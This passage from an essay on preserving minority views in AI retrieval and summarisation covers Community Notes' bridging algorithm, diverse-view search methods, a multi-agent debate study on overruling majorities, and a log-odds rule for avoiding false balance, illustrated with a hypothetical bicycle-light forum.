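
The rater term is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The algorithm infers the viewpoints from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. The note term is the approval that the rest of the equation doesn't explain, and it must be high for the note to appear publicly. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) uses the note term as a measure of helpfulness and the note's viewpoint as a measure of polarisation.

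Suppose the bicycle forum adopts this method. It has 80 Alder owners with a viewpoint of +1 and 20 Birch owners with a viewpoint of −1. The general mean is 0.3, the rater terms are zero, and a note needs a note term of at least 0.4.

| Note | Alder owners who approve | Birch owners who approve | Overall approval | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Alder is the best light ever made" | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.225 |
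| "Run time depends on the brightness setting" | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.425 |
| "A bench test found that the Birch lasts longer" | 20% | 95% | 35% | 0.275 |

Each note term is the average of the two groups' approval rates minus the general mean. Under majority rule, the forum would publish the first two notes. Bridging improves on this by blocking the boast. It also ranks the bench test above the boast, but still doesn't publish the test because most Alder owners dislike the result. It publishes only the note that nobody minds.

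Bridging rewards claims that both camps accept, so it can fail to reward a correct claim that is unwelcome to one of them. The algorithm can't distinguish a note that a camp rejects because it is wrong from one it rejects because it is embarrassing. *Community Notes* (2025) points out that bridging also does nothing about notes that nobody writes.

The same paper cites early research suggesting that, at least in some domains, notes rated helpful tend to be accurate. That is reassuring about the notes X publishes, but we can't tell from it how many accurate notes X leaves unpublished. Researchers would have to fact-check a sample of the unpublished notes to find out.

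Most notes remain unpublished. In a sample of about 30,000 notes on health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% never left the status "Needs More Ratings". Some of these notes were probably poor or unnecessary, and the figure doesn't separate notes that few people rated from notes that divided their raters. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024.

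The notes that do get a verdict arrive late. In the health sample, the median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the vote took another 7.2 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) says that waiting for raters with different perspectives may take longer than the period in which most misinformation spreads. A published note can also disappear if later ratings change its status.

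The shortage of raters seems to be getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that users submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that the total number of ratings rose by only about 3%, even though people, or software, wrote many more notes.

An AI system that reads only published notes will miss most of this material. It could also read the unpublished ones, using both numbers the algorithm calculates. A low note term with a viewpoint near zero suggests that neither camp found the note helpful. A low note term with a strong viewpoint means the camps disagree. In that case, the system should check the note's evidence instead of rejecting the note because it wasn't approved.

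### Searching and summarising for other views

Retrieval can hide minority views even when it doesn't use votes, because many retrievers select the documents whose wording is most similar to the question. *WARP* (2026), a method for summarising what a community thinks, adds three searches for positive experiences, the biggest complaints and neutral facts. These recover documents that the original similarity search ranks low. *DIVERGE* (2026) starts from an answer written from a particular viewpoint, has a model write a question that this answer would fit, and searches with that question.

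This could help in the bicycle example. A search for "which light lasts longer" might return ten pages that praise the Alder, but a search for complaints about the Alder's battery is more likely to find someone who measured how long it lasts.

But these searches distort the proportions. Suppose 980 reviews praise a light and 20 complain about it, and the system takes five reviews from each of three searches. Complaints make up a third of what the model reads but only 2% of all reviews. Summarizing opinions as "mixed" would be wrong. The system needs to give the model the original counts along with the selected reviews, so that the model can report that complaints exist but are rare.

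Standards for judging the summaries can have a similar problem. Under one of *WARP*'s evaluation prompts, the better answer is the one that covers more distinct viewpoints, "even if that means giving disproportionate space to rare opinions". That may suit a question about what sellers think of an online marketplace, where an unusual experience is worth hearing about, but it doesn't suit a question about how long a battery lasts.

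A summary can cover every viewpoint and still get the facts wrong. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) scores summaries from 1 to 5 by how many of an article's main arguments they include, and says that this doesn't necessarily measure factual accuracy. In *DIVERGE*, a model corrects inaccurate statements in its answer, but the prompt for this step forbids adding factual claims that the answer didn't already imply. The step could therefore remove a false claim about the Alder, but it couldn't add a bench test that the answer had left out.

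It is still unclear whether searching for diverse views makes factual answers more accurate. An experiment could test this using questions with known answers, including some where the best evidence is on an unpopular page and others where the popular pages are right. The second kind is needed because a system that always sided with the minority would score well on the first kind alone.

### Minority reports from AI agents

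*Minority Sentinel* is close to such an experiment, but it uses agents instead of web pages. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered 1,754 benchmark questions separately, then debated each one for two rounds. After the debates, they were split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenting model was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

The researchers compared several ways of deciding when to overrule the majority.

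| Method | Right to overrule | Wrong to overrule | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The first loss may be slightly overstated. The 511 include every split in which the dissenter was wrong, but if the majority was wrong too, siding with the dissenter doesn't lose a correct answer.

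The classifier, which isn't a language model, uses 22 features of the debate, such as how much support each side's reasoning received, whether the dissenter introduced new arguments, and how many agents changed sides without giving a reason. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features, but the classifier still gained 1.4 points without them. It worked best on mathematics problems, where a dissenter can point to a specific arithmetic error. All 11 of its interventions there were correct, and accuracy rose by 8 points. On common-sense questions, the dissenter was right in 54 of the splits (47%), but the classifier recovered the right answer in only three of them and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in two other splits.

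The gain of 1.7 points is probably too high, because the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. With a single cut-off for all six, the largest gain was 1.1 points. The models are also small or old by current standards.

These results count only dissent that survived the debate. An agent that was right at first but then joined the majority leaves no split to examine. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* found that majority pressure suppresses independent correction. A system could therefore require any agent whose first answer differs from the most common one to file a minority report before the debate. The report would contain the agent's answer, the evidence for it and the specific step it disputes in the others' reasoning. Whoever writes the final answer would see the report even if the agent later changed its answer.

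### False balance

All these safeguards give minority views more space than they would get in proportion to their numbers. Critics can reasonably worry about false balance, in which an answer makes a settled question look open by giving both sides equal space. A lone dissenter in *Minority Sentinel* was right about a quarter of the time, so even there, giving the two sides equal weight would have misled readers.

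Separating questions about opinion from questions about fact can help keep these views in the answer. If someone asks what cyclists think of the Alder, the system should report the views and roughly how common each one is. But the number of people on each side matters only as evidence when someone asks which light lasts longer.

For factual questions, the system can use the same log-odds weights as provenance weighting. A workable rule has two parts:

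1. Add up the weights of the dissent's separate origins, counting copies once. Keep the dissent if the total is at least 1.4, the weight of one source that is right 80% of the time.
2. Weigh the dissent against the evidence on the other side, and let the resulting probability determine how prominently the answer mentions it.

The table applies the rule to four cases in which someone claims that the Birch lasts longer. Bench tests are right 95% of the time, and rough home tests and bare opinions 60%. Before any evidence is counted, each light is equally likely to last longer.

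| Evidence for the Birch | Its weight | Evidence for the Alder | Chance that the Birch lasts longer | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bench test | 2.94 | One opinion with 40 reposts | 93% | Names the Birch |
| Five separate home tests | 2.03 | One bench test | 29% | Names the Alder as more likely and describes the home tests |
| One bench test | 2.94 | Three bench tests | 0.3% | Names the Alder and mentions the odd result briefly |
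| One opinion with 50 reposts | 0.41 | One bench test | 7% | Names the Alder and leaves the opinion out |

An answer can reasonably mention a claim with a 0.3% chance of being right and leave out one with a 7% chance. The 7% mostly reflects the bench test's own error rate. Without any dissent, the Birch would still have a 5% chance of lasting longer, so the dissenting opinion adds only about two points and gives the reader nothing to check. The conflicting bench test, by contrast, multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 19. It may also be right about something slightly different. If the tester ran the lights in freezing weather, a winter cyclist would want to know.

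This rule would exclude most of the claims people mean when they complain about false balance, since a conspiracy theory with a million reposts may have only one origin and no evidence. But the answer can still include claims that contradict experts. For example, if five strangers each ran a rough test independently, the answer can include their finding even if a laboratory found otherwise.

The cut-off of 1.4 is a choice, and it should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose one patient reports that a drug caused fainting, and such reports are right 60% of the time. The report has a weight of 0.41, so the rule would leave it out until there were four such independent reports. A system that answers questions about drug safety should mention the report much sooner and say that it comes from one person.
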